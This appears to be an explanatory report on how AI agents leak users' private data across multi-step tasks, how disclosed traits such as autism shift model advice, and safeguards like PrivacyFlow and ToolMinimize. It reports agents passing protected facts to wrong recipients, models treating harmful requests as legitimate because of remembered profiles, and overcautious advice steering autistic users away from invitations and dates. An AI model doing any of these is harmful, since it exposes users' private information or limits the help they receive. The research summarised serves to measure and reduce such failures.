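Even a fairly careful agent will probably leak something during a long job. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a test with 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars, notes and social media. New messages arrive between tasks, and the agent has to find the relevant ones itself. Every task can be completed without revealing a protected fact to the wrong person.

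Without special safeguards, the six models avoided leaks in 68% to 90% of individual tasks, but in only 13% to 53% of whole sequences. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks. If the tasks were independent, its chance of avoiding leaks in all six tasks of a sequence would be 0.895^6, or about 51%, close to the 53% that Staab and colleagues observed.

Between 86% and 92% of the leaks occurred in tasks that the agent otherwise completed successfully. A user who checks only that her flights are booked would have little reason to suspect that the airline also received her brother's medical history.

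Guo and colleagues tested the most recent models on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected fact reaches someone who shouldn't have it. They ran each model in one or more frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools. The table shows eight of the 12 combinations of model and framework.

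| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 97% | 44% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 94% | 49% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95% | 79% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96% | 88% | 96% |
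| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99% | 94% | 98% |

These rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also worded the instructions to encourage oversharing without asking for it, for example by requesting a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst in this test but best of the six models in PrivacyBench when no safeguards were used, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

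The agents also leaked some types of data much more than others: on average, 85% of personal preferences and 77% of booking details, but only 29% of social security numbers and 17% of credit card details. They seem to respond more to whether a fact looks sensitive than to whether the recipient needs it. In the flight booking, that tendency would help protect the password and the passport number, but it would do less to protect a remark about where the user is staying, or with whom.

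The companies have released newer versions of most of these models since the test. Every agent finished at least 94% of the tasks, so completing them is no longer the main difficulty.

### When background facts improve advice

An agent with less data has less to leak, but it may give worse advice. General advice on losing weight quickly could be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone recovering from an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a gap between safety ratings that took the user's circumstances into account and ratings that ignored them.

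The researchers then examined whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five background facts to each prompt, choosing the facts either by their relevance to safety or by how likely a person was to disclose them. The two lists may differ, because people can't be expected to volunteer a fact they don't know is important. An agent that waits for users to volunteer important facts may never learn them, so asking one good question could be safer than discouraging disclosure.

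A model can have the relevant facts about a user and still fail to use them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a profile of the user, but they failed to adapt their answers to what was safe for that person. They did better when prompted to reason through the problem first. The benchmark assumes that the agent already has the profile, and the researchers point out that a model can't fully adapt its answers if the user hasn't provided one.

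Personal facts can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a model may treat a harmful request as legitimate in light of what it remembers about the user. A question about lethal doses might look like professional curiosity if the model has an old note that the user is a nurse. Even if the note is true, the user could still be in danger.

### Disclosing autism

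Whether disclosure improves advice may also depend on who judges it. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied how models' advice changes when users say they are autistic. They wrote everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest, based on 12 stereotypes about autistic people. They collected 345,000 responses from six models to prompts that did or did not state that the user was autistic.

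Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Models became about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 74% of its responses when the user disclosed autism and in 16% when she didn't. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices.

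Wohn and colleagues showed examples of a model's advice to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about it. One valued the caution because she didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that the model had discouraged someone from asking out a romantic partner. A third said that such advice keeps a person safe but is "not helping you be you". Sometimes the same participant found the caution helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

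The experiment forced each model to choose between two options, which probably produced a larger effect than longer answers discussing both would have. All six models are old, and several were small, cheap versions. The responses also don't show which advice was better, since going home may be the right choice for one tired person and a missed opportunity for another.

Most participants said they would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, but several preferred to describe a particular trait or need. "I find crowded rooms exhausting" is more useful to the model than a diagnosis, and it reveals less. But a user who doesn't know which trait is relevant may need to share the diagnosis and let the model ask about specifics.

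### Three places to remove data

Developers can remove surplus data at three points: on the user's device, before the agent starts a task, or just before it contacts an outside service.

| Remedy | Who doesn't receive the removed data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the device | The provider, the model and outside services | It must predict what a model elsewhere will need |
| Selection before each task | The model that does the task, and outside services | It must predict what the task will involve |
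| Rewriting tool calls | Outside services | The provider and the model still have everything |

A filter on the device protects the most, but it has the least information to work with. Simple filters look for patterns such as card numbers and miss facts that a reader would infer. Li and Xu give the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital whose name suggests a diagnosis without containing a medical term. In their comparison, a conventional detector reduced the exposure of unnecessary data by 28%, while their own system reduced it by 74%.

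A smarter filter could use a small model to predict which data the larger model needs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers release such a predictor with each model, since models differ so much in what they need. For now, both small and large models make these predictions badly.

Selection before a task is the approach of AirGapAgent, the two-model design that keeps most of a user's data away from the model that talks to outsiders. Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2025), in *Structured Personalization*, treat the choice of data as a mathematical problem. They look for the set of facts S that gives the greatest usefulness U(S) within fixed limits, such as "at most three hobbies". They assume diminishing returns, so a new fact e adds at least as much to a small set A as to a larger set B that contains A:

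U(A ∪ {e}) − U(A) ≥ U(B ∪ {e}) − U(B).

One sample of a user's writing style helps an agent a lot, but a fourth similar sample adds little. If all the data has diminishing returns like this, a simple procedure that keeps adding the most useful remaining fact will always achieve at least half of the best possible usefulness. In 5,000 small simulated problems, it achieved 99.6% of the best possible on average and never less than 91%.

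Real personal data may not fit these assumptions. The mathematics requires that an extra fact never makes the result worse, but some autistic participants thought that disclosure had made their results worse. Some facts are also useful only in combination. The brother's medication has no bearing on the flights until the agent learns that a stopover country restricts the drug. Someone must also supply U, the usefulness of each set of facts, and models made similar judgments poorly in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Platnick and colleagues haven't tested the method on a working agent.

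Staab and colleagues designed a safeguard, PrivacyFlow, that selects which data to share before the agent acts. It drafts a plan, lists the data each recipient would get and works out what that recipient could infer from it. It then trims the plan, blocks it or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 38% to 69%. A plain instruction to protect privacy, tested on three models, changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most about three points and slightly lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

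The planning took Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly four times as long. Its average score for completing tasks barely fell, from 0.97 to 0.94, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 89%. Consulting the user as often as GPT-5.4 did would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. A model played the user in these tests and approved most plans, so real people might approve fewer.

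ToolMinimize acts last, after the agent has written a tool call. It scores the personal data in the call by adding up S × E × N for each item. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is its exposure, from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 1 if the service doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. A hotel search that mentioned the user's epilepsy and her brother's medication would score 4 + 4 = 8. Removing both would bring the score to zero.

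The software then deletes unnecessary items or makes them less specific. On 307 tool calls from three models, it lowered the scores by 81% to 92%, typically in under two milliseconds. But it can remove only what it detects, and the basic version caught just 44% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. It also keeps the whole contents of any required field, so an unnecessary remark about a job loss stays in the body of an email. An optional check by GPT-4o catches such remarks but adds most of a second to each call.

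### Facts that matter later

All three remedies involve predicting which data a task will need, and the prediction can be wrong. PrivacyFlow caused 240 new task failures with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 178 of them, the agent did only part of the job, mostly because the plan had left out information the task needed. Li and Xu ran 20 tasks from start to finish with ToolMinimize, and four failed because the software had removed an address from a request for directions.

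The same thing could happen to the shortened flight request. Suppose the airline cancels the daytime flight and offers a seat at 11 p.m. An agent that knows only about the request for daytime flights might treat it as a mild preference and accept the seat. If it knew about the user's epilepsy, it would probably look for a flight the next morning. The phrase "daytime flights" left out how much the timing mattered. "No overnight flights, for medical reasons" would have included that without naming her condition, though it reveals more than the shorter version.

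It is much easier to find the right wording afterwards than at the start, so it helps if removed data can be recovered. Rewriting a tool call to omit a fact leaves that fact in the conversation, where the agent can still use it when plans change. A filter on the user's device can keep the original and let the agent ask for it, which gives the provider less data but depends on the user being available. If she is asleep when the airline cancels her flight, the agent has to decide with what it has, and the PrivacySkills results suggest that it may open her inbox to find out more.
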